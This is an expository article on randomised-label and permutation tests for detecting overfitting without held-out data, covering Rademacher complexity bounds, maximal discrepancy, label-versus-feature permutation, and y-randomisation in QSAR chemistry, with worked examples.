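# Randomised-label tests for detecting overfitting without held-out data

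## Overfitting, held-out data and the idea of scrambling labels

A randomised-label test checks for overfitting using only the training data. The tester replaces some or all of the labels with random ones, retrains the model from scratch, and measures how well it fits the random labels.

The test belongs to supervised machine learning, in which a computer works out a general rule from examples that already have answers. To build a spam filter, for example, someone collects emails, labels each one "spam" or "not spam", and runs a training procedure on them. The procedure produces a trained model that predicts the label of a new email. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, distinguish the procedure from any one model it produces, and this distinction is important for this test. The learner is the whole procedure: the form of the model, the algorithm that adjusts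 it, any penalty on complexity, and the length of training.

Training accuracy is the share of training examples whose given label the model predicts, but the filter's owner wants high accuracy on next month's email. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on new data from the same distribution, so a filter that gets 99% of its training emails right and 80% of new ones has a gap of 19 points. A small gap doesn't prove that a filter is good, because one that guesses by tossing a coin scores about 50% on both and has almost no gap.

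A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training set that do not recur in new data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of a physicist who measures the force needed to drag objects of different weights across a rough surface. A straight line passes close to all the measurements, and a wriggling curve passes exactly through them. The curve has the better training score, but most physicists would still favour the line. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) notes that performance on the training data can reveal that a model is too simple, but not that it has overfitted. The standard way to detect overfitting is to use held-out data, which are labelled examples that the tester keeps out of training and uses only to measure performance.

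### When held-out data are missing or untrustworthy

The most obvious problem with holding out data is a shortage of examples. Each example held out is one fewer to train on, and a small held-out set gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. With 50 held-out examples and a model whose true accuracy is 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Small datasets are fairly common. Yu, Hamdan and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Comparison between Cross-Validation and Mutation-Validation in Model Selection*, worked with one brain-imaging dataset of 158 people and 4,950 measurements per person. The usual solution at that size is cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts, trains once for each part with that part left out, and averages the scores on the left-out parts. This uses every example for both training and testing, but it requires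 more computation, and heavy reuse of the left-out parts can itself cause overfitting.

Held-out data are sometimes unavailable. Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2019), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, imagine a client, Arthur, who asks an untrusted contractor, Merlin, to build a model from public data that accumulate slowly, such as companies' quarterly statements and share returns. Because Merlin can train on all the existing data, Arthur has no fresh examples to check the model with and would have to wait months for the next quarter's data.

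Held-out data can also share the faults of the training set. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Validation Using Mutated Training Labels* that testers usually draw the held-out sample at random from the same collection, so any bias in the collection inflates the score. In drug discovery, for example, laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists choose by hand which compounds to label, and the held-out compounds come from that same hand-picked set. Scrambling labels does not remove this bias, since it uses the same collection, but it avoids the need to set part of the data aside.

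Reusing a test set repeatedly causes a subtler problem. If a developer picks each new model based on earlier test scores, the choice comes to depend on the accidents of the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, stress that hiding the test examples does not prevent this, because the scores alone reveal enough about them. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that for k models fixed in advance and n test examples, the largest error in measured accuracy is of the order of √(log k / n). For models chosen adaptively, it can reach √(k / n) in the worst case, which is about twelve times as large for a thousand models, ignoring constants. In an extreme example given in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers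 of the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract puzzles, had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks.

Overfitting to the test set seems to be much milder in ordinary practice than in the worst case. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 configurations (learning rate and similar settings) and chose the best one twice, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the result significantly on every benchmark. But on three of the benchmarks, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs in 20 of 24 pairings of architecture and benchmark, and the ranking of models barely changed.

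Allouah and Duchi tested deliberate gaming by attacking four language-model benchmarks with random combinations of existing models, using the published feedback to build a final entry. When the leaderboard released task-by-task results for every entry that no earlier one dominated, the final entry came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. When it released only new records in the overall score, the figure was 49%. They leave open how often this happens in normal development. Reuse is therefore a fairly weak reason to distrust a held-out set that honest people have consulted a few dozen times, but a stronger one when entrants' rankings affect how much money they make.

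The last problem is wrong labels in the held-out set. People who sort email make mistakes, and when a held-out label is wrong, a correct prediction is counted as an error. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025), on choosing clinical models, warns that such errors penalise the stronger model most, and can shrink or reverse a real difference between models. With two classes, if a fifth of the held-out labels are wrong at random, a model that is truly 95% accurate measures 77% on average, and one that is truly 85% accurate measures 71%. The difference shrinks from ten points to six, which is easy to miss in a small sample.

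### A hundred points on a line

Chatterjee and Mishchenko treat a lookup table as the extreme case of overfitting. It stores every training example with its label, then returns the stored label for any input that matches and class 0 for anything else. A very limited learner provides a contrast on a toy problem with 100 points, evenly spaced along a line and numbered 1 to 100. The true label is 0 for points 1 to 50 and 1 for points 51 to 100. The limited learner can choose only one cut, predicting 0 below it and 1 above it, and it picks the cut with the highest training accuracy.

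Both learners score 100% on the true labels. New points that fall between the old ones would show the difference between them, because the lookup table would output 0 for every new point and be right half the time, while the threshold would almost always be right. But suppose there are no new points.

If we replace each of the 100 labels with the result of a coin toss and train both learners again, the lookup table stores the new labels and still scores 100%. The threshold learner gets about 57 or 58 points right on average, slightly more than 50 because it picks whichever of 101 possible cuts fits best. Rademacher complexity is this edge over chance, averaged over random labellings and rescaled so that a perfect fit counts as 1. The two learners scored the same on the true labels but now differ by more than 40 percentage points, and the comparison used no held-out examples.

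The lookup table would have scored 100% whatever the labels were, so its 100% on the true labels is no evidence that it found a rule. The threshold makes a single cut, which can perfectly fit only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the points, so a perfect score would have been extremely unlikely if the labels had been noise.

### Redrawn, permuted and flipped labels

Testers scramble labels in three ways, and scrambling the same percentage of labels can make quite different numbers of them wrong. A redrawn label is picked uniformly at random from all the classes, so it can match the original. The coin tosses above were redraws. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues redrew labels, both for the whole training set and for a chosen share of it. Permuted labels are the original labels shuffled among the examples, which keeps the class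 frequencies the same. A flipped label always differs from the original. *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (2022) uses flipping so that every altered label is certain to be false.

With C classes, a redrawn label matches the original with probability 1/C, so redrawing a share r of the labels flips a share r(C − 1)/C of all labels on average. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) gives the same formula. For two classes the share flipped is r/2, so redrawing the labels of 40 of the 100 points on the line flips about 20. For ten classes it is 0.9r, and the difference between redrawn and flipped labels hardly matters.

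With two classes, flipping each label with probability one half destroys all the information in the labels, just as a full redraw does. Raising the flip rate above one half brings information back, which does not happen with redrawing. If the tester flips every label, the pattern is reversed but intact, and a learner can find it as easily as before.

Scores on permuted labels can be misleading when one class dominates. If 10 of 100 emails are spam, shuffling the labels changes only 18 of them on average, and a model that always answers "not spam" scores 90% on the shuffled labels without memorising any. Redrawing every label at random, with both classes equally likely, changes about 50 labels and lowers the same model's score to about 50%. A score on scrambled labels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a model that memorised nothing would score.

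The literature uses "symmetric noise" for two of these procedures. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) uses it to mean redrawing a label from all classes, while *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) uses it to mean flipping a label to one of the other classes. On a two-class problem with 50% symmetric noise, redrawing leaves a quarter of the labels wrong, so there is still plenty to learn, but flipping leaves half of them wrong, so there is nothing to learn.

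### Why the test measures the learner

Every version of the test involves retraining, and each run has to start from a new, untrained model so that nothing carries over from the earlier training. Zhang, Harman and colleagues describe this in software-testing terms, with the learner as the program under test, the training data as its input, and the trained model's behaviour as its output.

A third learner, nearest neighbour, gives any new point the label of the closest training point. Trained on the true labels, it switches from 0 to 1 halfway between points 50 and 51. If the threshold learner also puts its cut halfway, the two trained models make the same prediction at every position on the line. But when both learners are trained on the coin-toss labels instead, nearest neighbour scores 100% on those labels and the threshold learner 57 or 58%. Comparing the predictions of the models trained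 on the true labels could not have revealed this difference.

Arthur therefore cannot run a randomised-label test on what Merlin gave him. He would need Merlin's procedure, including any search through many candidate models, because that search is part of the learner. Chatterjee and Mishchenko observe that the final model may show no trace of the search. Arthur has little hope of telling a good model from a lookup table if he has only a black box and the training examples. Chatterjee and Mishchenko propose looking at the model's internal signals instead.

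Training length is also part of the learner. Chatterjee and Mishchenko trained one network architecture three times on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Two passes over the true labels gave 97% accuracy on both training and validation images. A hundred passes gave 99.90% and 98.24%. Then they permuted the labels and trained for 300 passes, which gave 91.27% on the training images and 9.73% on the validation images, about chance for ten digits. The third run shows that this architecture can memorise most of 60,000 arbitrary labels if it trains for 300 passes. The two-pass learner may be able to memorise far fewer, and testing it would require training on permuted labels for only two passes.

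### Memorising, finding a pattern, and the gap

A high score on scrambled labels reflects how much a learner can memorise. It is not enough to diagnose overfitting, because it doesn't establish whether the learner found any real pattern in the true labels or how large its generalisation gap is. Among the learners on the line, these three properties do not always go together.

| Learner | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, redrawn labels | Accuracy on new points after training on true labels |
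|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | 100% | over 99% |
| One threshold | 100% | about 57% | over 99% |

The score on redrawn labels directly shows whether a model can memorise. Comparing it with the score on true labels can give evidence of whether there was a pattern to find. The threshold scored 100% on true labels and 57% on redrawn ones, which is strong evidence of a pattern. The lookup table and nearest neighbour scored 100% on both, which is no evidence either way, although nearest neighbour did capture the pattern. The test gives these two models identical results even though the gap between training and held-out accuracy is about 50 points for the lookup table and close to zero for nearest neighbour.

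Like nearest neighbour, real neural networks can fit both true and random labels perfectly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of the Inception image network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs, without data augmentation or weight decay (two common guards against overfitting). It reached 100% training accuracy on both the true labels and random ones. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, even though the network's capacity to memorise was the same.

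Capacity that is harmless with clean labels becomes harmful once some of the original labels are wrong. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf work through a case in which the correct label is the same everywhere on an interval, but each recorded label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Nearest neighbour still scores 100% on its training set because it reproduces the wrong labels too. On new data with the same error rate, it agrees with the recorded label about 82% of the time, 18 points below its training score. The best possible rule would manage 90%.

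## Fitting fully random labels: Rademacher complexity and its estimation

Rademacher complexity measures how far a class of models can beat chance on coin-toss labels, as the threshold learner did, and a theorem connects it to the generalisation gap. The class contains every model a learner could output, which for the threshold learner means every possible cut.

### The definition, and why retraining estimates it

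Write the two labels as −1 and +1. Let H be the class of models, x₁, …, xₙ the training inputs, and σ₁, …, σₙ independent coin tosses that each come out +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of H on these inputs is

R̂(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

Here h(xᵢ) is the prediction of model h for input i. The maximum is the best agreement any model achieves with one set of tosses (strictly it is a supremum, because a best model may not exist), and E_σ averages this over all sets of tosses. "Empirical" means that the inputs stay fixed. Averaging again over new samples of n inputs gives the plain Rademacher complexity. The true labels do not appear in the formula.

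The product σᵢ h(xᵢ) is +1 when the prediction matches the toss and −1 when it does not. If a model gets a share e of the tosses wrong, the average product is (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e. The model with the highest correlation is therefore the one with the lowest error, and

R̂(H) = 1 − 2 × (the expected lowest error on random labels).

This is why training on random labels estimates the complexity. The best threshold on the line gets about 42.5% of the random labels wrong on average, so the class of thresholds has a complexity of about 0.15. A lookup table gets none wrong, so its complexity is 1. A class with only one model offers no choice of fit, so it gets half of the labels wrong on average and has a complexity of 0.

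Published values may not be directly comparable because authors scale them differently. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use 2/n instead of 1/n and also count a strong negative correlation as a good fit. Their value is therefore at least twice the one defined here, and their error bound uses half of it.

### From random labels to a bound on error

Probability theorists had long used random signs in proofs. In 2001 Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, proposed using them to calculate a penalty from the training data. A developer could add this penalty to the training error when choosing between simpler and richer classes of models. Older penalties relied on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. Koltchinskii showed that these older penalties are conservative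 upper bounds on the new one. A bound that only counts labellings is also conservative. The thresholds can produce 101 labellings of the 100 points, so the counting bound in the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives a complexity of at most √(2 log 101 / 100), or about 0.30, which is twice the actual value.

The same chapter proves the main guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every model in H satisfies

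true error ≤ training error + R̂(H) + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where the true error is the expected error on new data and log is the natural logarithm. The last two terms together limit the generalisation gap. Because the statement holds for every model in H at once, it covers whichever one the training procedure picks, however hard it searched. It does assume that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new data, and that someone fixed H before looking at them. If Merlin tried twenty architectures before delivering a model to Arthur, H has to include the models from all twenty.

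The proof bounds the largest gap between true error and training error over all models in H. Replacing one training example changes any model's training error, and therefore the largest gap, by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about quantities that depend only slightly on each of many independent inputs, then implies that the largest gap is unlikely to be far above its average. Allowing for this deviation adds one √(log(2/δ) / 2n) term to the bound.

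We can bound the average by imagining a second sample of n examples from the same distribution. A model's true error is its expected error on this second sample, so the average largest gap is no more than the average of the largest difference between a model's errors on the two samples. We then pair each example in the first sample with one in the second, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether the two trade places. Both come from the same distribution, so the trades leave the average unchanged, but each trade reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the difference. This step, called symmetrisation, introduces the random signs σᵢ. Separating the two samples then gives an upper limit of twice the average best correlation between the random signs and a model's errors on one sample.

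The true labels drop out at the end. If we count an error as 1 and a correct prediction as 0, the loss on example i is (1 − yᵢ h(xᵢ))/2, where yᵢ is the true label. Multiplying a fair random sign by yᵢ gives another fair random sign, so the correlation with errors is half the correlation with predictions. This half cancels the factor of two, leaving the complexity averaged over possible samples. Replacing that average with the complexity on the actual sample requires McDiarmid's inequality again and adds another 2√(log(2/δ) / 2n), which explains the factor of 3 in the bound.

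Suppose a model has a training error of 0.05 on 10,000 examples, and the lowest error in its class on random labels averages 0.47. The complexity is 1 − 2 × 0.47 = 0.06. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the last term is 3√(log 40 / 20,000), or about 0.04. The true error is then at most 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.15, so the model should get at least 85% of new examples right.

A held-out set would give a much tighter bound here. If the developer kept back 2,000 of the 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true error at most 2.7 points above the held-out error, while the Rademacher bound allows 10 points above the training error at the same confidence. For small datasets, the Rademacher bound is nearly useless. With 158 examples, as in the brain-imaging dataset, its last term alone is 0.32. For the threshold learner on 100 points, that term is 0.41, and adding the complexity of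 0.15 gives a bound of 0.56, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss, even though the model gets over 99% of new points right.

The bound is also only an upper limit, so a high complexity doesn't show that a model has overfitted. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, note that guarantees for a whole class can be too restrictive, because a rich class may still contain models that generalise well. Nearest neighbour had almost no gap on the clean line, but its class has a complexity of 1, so the bound is useless for it. The bound has the same problem with large neural networks, whose complexity can also be close to 1.

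### Estimating the complexity

The tester only needs the training inputs and a way to retrain:

1. Set aside the original labels and keep the n inputs.
2. Give each input a label of −1 or +1 by a fair coin toss.
3. Train from scratch, looking for the model in the class with the lowest error on these labels, and record that error e.
4. Calculate 1 − 2e.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new tosses and average the results.

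*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes this simulation as computationally demanding, because each repetition requires finding the best model again. But a large dataset needs very few repetitions. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that even with a single set of random labels, the probability that the estimate is off by at least any fixed amount falls exponentially with n.

McDiarmid's inequality also shows how many draws are needed. Changing one coin toss changes the best value of 1 − 2e by at most 2/n, so the average of k draws falls short of R̂(H) by more than t with probability at most exp(−knt²/2). For 95% confidence, k should be about 6/(nt²). With 10,000 examples, one draw gives a margin of about 0.025 and six draws give 0.01. With 100 examples, a margin of 0.01 takes 600 draws, although each is likely to be quick. The tester must add the margin t to the bound and the chance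 of a bad estimate to δ. In the worked example, six draws would turn "at most 0.15 with 95% confidence" into "at most 0.16 with 90% confidence".

### When the optimiser misses the best fit

Step 3 is the weak point because the definition requires the best fit in the whole class. Finding that fit is NP-hard for some classes, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) notes that ordinary training can approximate the best fit but exact evaluation is difficult. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls exact evaluation intractable in practical settings and develops an empirical substitute.

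An imperfect optimiser always makes the complexity estimate, and therefore the bound, too low, because it reaches a higher error on random labels than the best model in the class. Suppose that in the worked example the optimiser stopped at an error of 0.47 when some model in the class had an error of 0.40. The true complexity would be 0.20 and the correct bound 0.29, almost twice the reported 0.15. More draws wouldn't help, because every draw would be off in the same direction. A poor learning rate or short training on the random labels could therefore make almost any class seem unlikely to overfit.

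Models the optimiser never finds can sometimes be left out of the class. The guarantee in Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi's *Model Selection and Error Estimation* still applies if the algorithm falls short only because it searches a smaller subset of the class, which the tester can then treat as the class. But this requires the search to find the best model in the same subset whatever the labels are. Gradient descent may well reach models on patterned labels that it would not reach on random ones, even when those models would have fitted the random labels better. The random-label run then underestimates the complexity of the set of models that the learner can produce.

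*Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) studies self-adaptive training, which uses the network's own predictions to adjust the labels during training. Unlike ordinary training, this method could not fit random labels on CIFAR-10, and its measured complexity seemed to fall towards 0 as the training set grew. The paper takes this as a sign that a proof of low complexity might be possible, and the evidence supports little more than that. The networks are still capable of fitting the labels, and their failure to do so in some training runs does not prove that every run would fail. The measurement is good evidence that self-adaptive training resists memorising random labels, but putting the measured value into the theorem would not give a guaranteed bound.

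For some classes the tester can avoid the problem. With cuts on a line, for example, a computer can try every cut. Bartlett and Mendelson show that weighted averages of a set of simple models have exactly the same complexity as the simple models, so it's enough to find the best simple model. They also derive upper bounds on the complexity that require no training. For linear scores whose weight vector has length at most B, on inputs of length at most r, the complexity is at most Br/√n in the scaling used here. These results are about real-valued scores rather than yes-or-no predictions, so the matching error bound penalises a training example unless its score is on the right side by some margin. A smaller margin increases the weight on the complexity.

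### Flipping exactly half the labels

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi also proposed a version without coin tosses, in work published in journal form in 2002. This version splits the training set into two equal halves and subtracts each model's error on the second half from its error on the first. The maximal discrepancy is the largest such difference in the class. A rich class will contain some model that does badly on one half and well on the other, even though both halves come from the same distribution.

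Finding this model takes one retraining run. Flip all the labels in the first half and leave the second half alone. If a model's original errors on the two halves were L₁ and L₂, its error on the altered data is

e = ½(1 − L₁) + ½L₂ = ½ − ½(L₁ − L₂).

The model with the lowest e therefore has the largest discrepancy, which is 1 − 2e, as before. Bartlett and Mendelson state the bound as training error plus maximal discrepancy plus 3√(log(1/δ) / 2n). If the lowest error after flipping were 0.47 in the worked example, the bound would again be about 0.15.

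The order of the data matters because the theorem assumes independent examples, and the points on the line are sorted, with every 0 before every 1. Flipping the labels in the first half without shuffling would set every label to 1, which a single cut fits perfectly. The maximal discrepancy would then be 1, and the threshold learner would look as flexible as a lookup table. Shuffling the points before splitting them lowers the discrepancy to between 0.1 and 0.2 on average.

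Both methods have the weakness that they depend on finding the best fit. Bartlett and colleagues saw an advantage in being able to use the same approximate algorithm for the real and flipped labels. They were mainly interested in choosing between classes of models, and they proved that adding either penalty to the training error gives a nearly optimal trade-off between too simple a class and too rich a one. Averaging over random flips required more training runs but gave somewhat better constants. For data of size n, the fixed part of the extra error was 2.77/√n with random flips and 4.70/√n with the single split, a difference of about two percentage points at n = 10,000.

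### Which labellings a learner produces

Researchers can also measure a learner's flexibility on inputs it has not seen. If training on different random labels leads to very different predictions on the same new inputs, the learner depends strongly on its training labels. Sandoval Segura, Lauw and colleagues (2019), in *The Labeling Distribution Matrix (LDM)*, built a measure from this idea. They used the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. In each run they set some flowers aside, permuted the labels, trained a model, and recorded the probability it gave each possible labelling of the set-aside flowers. Five flowers and three species allow 3⁵ = 243 labellings, so each run produces a column of 243 probabilities, and the columns from many runs form the matrix. The method needs no correct labels for the set-aside flowers.

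To reduce the matrix to one number, they fitted a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over lists of probabilities) and calculated its entropy. Higher entropy was supposed to mean a more flexible learner. They also tried a much simpler "label recorder", which draws random labels for all 150 flowers, trains the learner on them, and counts how many labels the model reproduces, averaged over 1,000 trials. This method is close to the estimation procedure above, but it handles three classes and uses whatever model the learner outputs. The last column of the table rescales the count so that chance (50 labels) is 0 and a perfect fit is 1.

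| Learner | Entropy of the matrix | Random labels reproduced, of 150 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nearest neighbour | −17,227 | 149.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 nearest neighbours | −18,175 | 93.74 | 0.44 |
| 5 nearest neighbours | −8,429 | 82.85 | 0.33 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | −1,178 | 73.26 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | −1,728 | 60.79 | 0.11 |

The entropy puts the nearest-neighbour learners in almost the reverse of the expected order. Voting among ten neighbours smooths out individual labels, so it should be far less flexible than copying one neighbour's label, but its entropy is much higher. Sandoval Segura and colleagues acknowledge this failure and suggest it is likely because the entropy combines how much the predictions vary between runs with how uncertain they are within each run. The single-neighbour learner always puts all its probability on one labelling, while a vote of ten spreads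 it over many, which can raise the entropy without making the learner more flexible.

The label recorder ranks the learners in the right order. Its estimate for one nearest neighbour falls just short of 150, plausibly because two flowers with identical measurements would receive different random labels two times out of three, and the learner could then reproduce only one of them. However, Sandoval Segura and colleagues present the raw counts as estimates of capacity, with only a small allowance for lucky guesses. With three classes, guessing would match 50 of the 150 labels on average. Naive Bayes, which summarises each class by the average and spread of its measurements, scores 60.79, so most of its score comes from guessing rather than memorisation.

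## Permutation tests: is the fit better than chance?

Rademacher complexity ignores the real labels, so it can't show whether they follow a pattern. A permutation test compares how well the learner fits the real labels with how well it fits shuffled ones. The tester trains the learner on the real labels and records a score, such as training accuracy, then shuffles the labels many times and retrains after each shuffle. The tester then counts how often the shuffled labels give a score at least as good as the real one.

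The null hypothesis is that the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. If that is true, any label could just as well have belonged to any other example, and the real arrangement is one of many equally likely ones. Its score could then fall anywhere in the ranking. With m random permutations, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of permuted scores at least as good as the real one) / (1 + m).

When the null hypothesis holds, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This is true for any learner, score and sample size, so the test suits datasets too small for the Rademacher bound.

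Suppose eight points on a line have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the learner splits them with a single cut. A cut after the third point gets seven of the eight right. Four 0s and four 1s can be arranged in only 70 ways, so we can go through them all.

| Points that the best cut gets right | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of arrangements | 14 | 28 | 20 | 7 | 1 |

Eight of the 70 arrangements, including the real one, allow a score of seven or more. The p-value is 8/70, or about 0.11, so the training accuracy of 88% is weak evidence of a pattern. If the labels had been perfectly sorted, the p-value would have been 1/70, or 0.014. Larger datasets have too many arrangements to go through, so the tester uses a random sample. If 11 out of 99 random shuffles scored seven or more, the estimated p-value would be (1 + 11)/(1 + 99) = 0.12.

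The 1 added to each count stands for the real arrangement, which is itself possible under the null hypothesis. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) reports that published genomics papers often calculate the p-value incorrectly and understate it by about 1/m. For example, if none of 99 shuffles matches the real score, leaving out the 1 gives a p-value of 0 instead of 0.01. With the correct formula, a p-value as low as 0.05 requires at least 19 permutations, and each one means training the learner again.

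### Permuting labels and permuting features

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studies two permutation tests with different null hypotheses. The first permutes the labels, as above, and a small p-value means the classifier has found a real connection between the inputs and the classes.

The second test permutes the features, which are the measured properties of each example, instead of the labels. It shuffles each feature's values separately among examples of the same class. In a spam filter whose features record which words an email contains, this changes which words occur together but not how many spam emails contain each word. The null hypothesis is that the features are independent of each other within each class. A small p-value means that the classifier's score depends on combinations of features.

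Suppose a spam filter looks at two words, each of which appears in half of the spam and half of the genuine emails. Spam always contains exactly one of them, and genuine email contains both or neither. A filter that considers the words together classifies every email correctly, although neither word is useful alone. Permuting the labels, or permuting the features within each class, makes every combination of the words about equally common in both classes. Either permutation therefore lowers the filter's accuracy to about 50%, so both tests give a small p-value.

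Now suppose that each word appears in 90% of spam and 10% of genuine email, independently of the other word. The label test still gives a small p-value, but the feature test gives a large one because there are no combinations to exploit. The large p-value suggests that a simpler learner that treats each word separately, such as naive Bayes, would probably do as well. It doesn't mean that the filter has overfitted or failed to find a pattern.

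### Y-randomisation in chemistry

Chemists use the label-permutation test, which they call y-randomisation or y-scrambling. The y is a compound's biological activity, which their models predict from descriptors, numbers that describe the compound's structure, such as how readily it dissolves in fat. Activity is usually a number too, so they measure fit with r², the share of the variation in activity that the model explains, or with F, which compares explained with unexplained variation and allows for the number of descriptors.

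*y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (Rücker, Rücker and Meringer, 2007) defines the test as comparing the original model's r² with that of models built for permuted activities, using the original descriptor pool and model-building procedure. Repeating the whole procedure matters because chemists often start with dozens of descriptors and keep only the few that fit best. This selection is part of the learner and can find descriptors that match the real activities by chance, so it must be rerun on the full pool for each permutation.

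Kubinyi (2004), in *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*, measured how much it matters to repeat the descriptor search each time the activities are scrambled, using a standard set of 31 compounds with 53 candidate descriptors. Of the 317,682 possible models with one to four descriptors, the best uses three and has an F of 23.27. He first kept those three descriptors fixed and refitted the model to scrambled activities 1,000 times. F was below 6.6 in 95% of these runs and above 9.9 in only 1%. He then ran the test correctly, searching all 317,682 models again after every scramble, and the 95% limit rose to 12.3. The real model passes both tests, but a model with an F of 10 would have looked significant at the 1% level in the first and failed even at the 5% level in the second.

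The same rule applies to tests that use held-out data. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends repeating the whole calculation of the score, including training, for each permutation, instead of only the second half.

A chemist can also keep the activities and replace the descriptors with random numbers. Rücker and colleagues found that this is a stricter test than y-randomisation, because real descriptors tend to be correlated with each other. Fifty overlapping descriptors give the search fewer chances of a chance fit than fifty independent columns of random numbers. Kubinyi's results are consistent with this. In his runs with scrambled or random descriptors, the 95% limit for F was as high as 16.3, and it rose with the size of the pool, from 13.0 with 30 random descriptors to 18.1 with 80. He estimated that it would take 120 to 150 random descriptors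 to beat the real model more than 5% of the time.

Rücker and colleagues propose comparing a model with both baselines. If its r² falls between them, the model fits better than chance for its own pool of descriptors (the null hypothesis of the permutation test) but not for a pool of independent ones. Readers of a published model often can't run y-randomisation, because the paper doesn't give the values of all the descriptors considered, but they can still run the random-number version. Rücker and colleagues applied their test to several recently published models, and some failed.

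### Examples that come in groups

Shuffling labels individually assumes that the examples are interchangeable. Biomedical data often violate this assumption, because thousands of images may come from a few dozen patients, and all the images from one patient share a label. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) therefore permute the labels by patient or bacterial strain in *Beyond Perfect Scores*. They retrain after each permutation and use accuracy on test images as the score.

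They checked the method on MNIST, treating each of the ten digits as a group. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 "treated" and 5 to 9 "untreated", and used rotation as the treatment effect. With no rotation, there was no treatment effect, but a small convolutional network still classified 98.51% of the test images correctly. The p-value was 0.9080 in their results table (0.9685 in the text), because the network could recognise the digits and so learn almost any other split of them equally well. With a rotation of 10 degrees, accuracy rose only to 99.70%, but the p-value fell to 0.0080. Shuffling the labels image by image would have wrongly made the result for the unrotated digits look highly significant, because test accuracy on the permuted labels would have been close to 50%.

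Permuting by group leaves fewer arrangements, which limits what the test can detect. Wadduwage and colleagues permuted by group in a study of light spectra from five strains of *Staphylococcus aureus*, two resistant to the antibiotic methicillin and three not. Their three models had accuracies of 70% to 80% and p-values of 0.8 to 1.0, which they interpret as consistent evidence that the spectra contain no sign of resistance. The p-values do show that permuted labels often give accuracies this high. But there are only ten ways to choose two strains out of five, so the p-value could not have been below 0.1 however strong the signal was, and five strains are too few to establish that there is no signal.

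### A small p-value does not rule out overfitting

The null hypothesis is that there is no pattern, so a small p-value is evidence of some pattern. It doesn't show that the learner found only that pattern. A learner can pick up a real rule, memorise many of the examples that break it, and still fit the real labels better than every permuted set.

In the earlier example of 100 points on a line, suppose ten labels in each half are wrong. One learner makes a single cut. Another makes the same cut and then memorises ten of the points that the cut misclassifies.

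| Learner | Training accuracy, given labels | Average training accuracy, permuted labels | p-value with 999 permutations | Accuracy on new points with the same error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut | about 80% | about 56% | 0.001 | about 80% |
| One cut and ten memorised points | about 90% | about 66% | 0.001 | about 80% |

Both learners have the smallest p-value that 999 permutations allow, but the first has almost no generalisation gap and the second has a gap of about ten points. The permuted scores show that the learners differ in how much they can memorise. The p-value does not reflect this difference because it depends only on how many permuted scores reached the real one, and for both learners none did.

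A search that finds a highly significant model in all 31 of Kubinyi's compounds rarely finds one that predicts well when it has only 21 of them. Kubinyi drew 21 compounds at random, searched all the possible models for the best one, and used it to predict the activities of the other ten. Over 1,000 draws, about 75% of the best models scored above 0.6 in leave-one-out cross-validation within the 21 compounds, but only 1.6% had an r² above 0.6 on the ten held-out compounds, and only about 44% predicted better than the average activity. (Elsewhere he counts 56 models in 1,000 that scored above 0.6 on both measures, which is inconsistent with 1.6% but still a small share.) The comparison with the scrambling test is loose, because that test used all 31 compounds, and ten compounds give a noisy estimate of r². But poor prediction was too common to be explained by a few unlucky draws.

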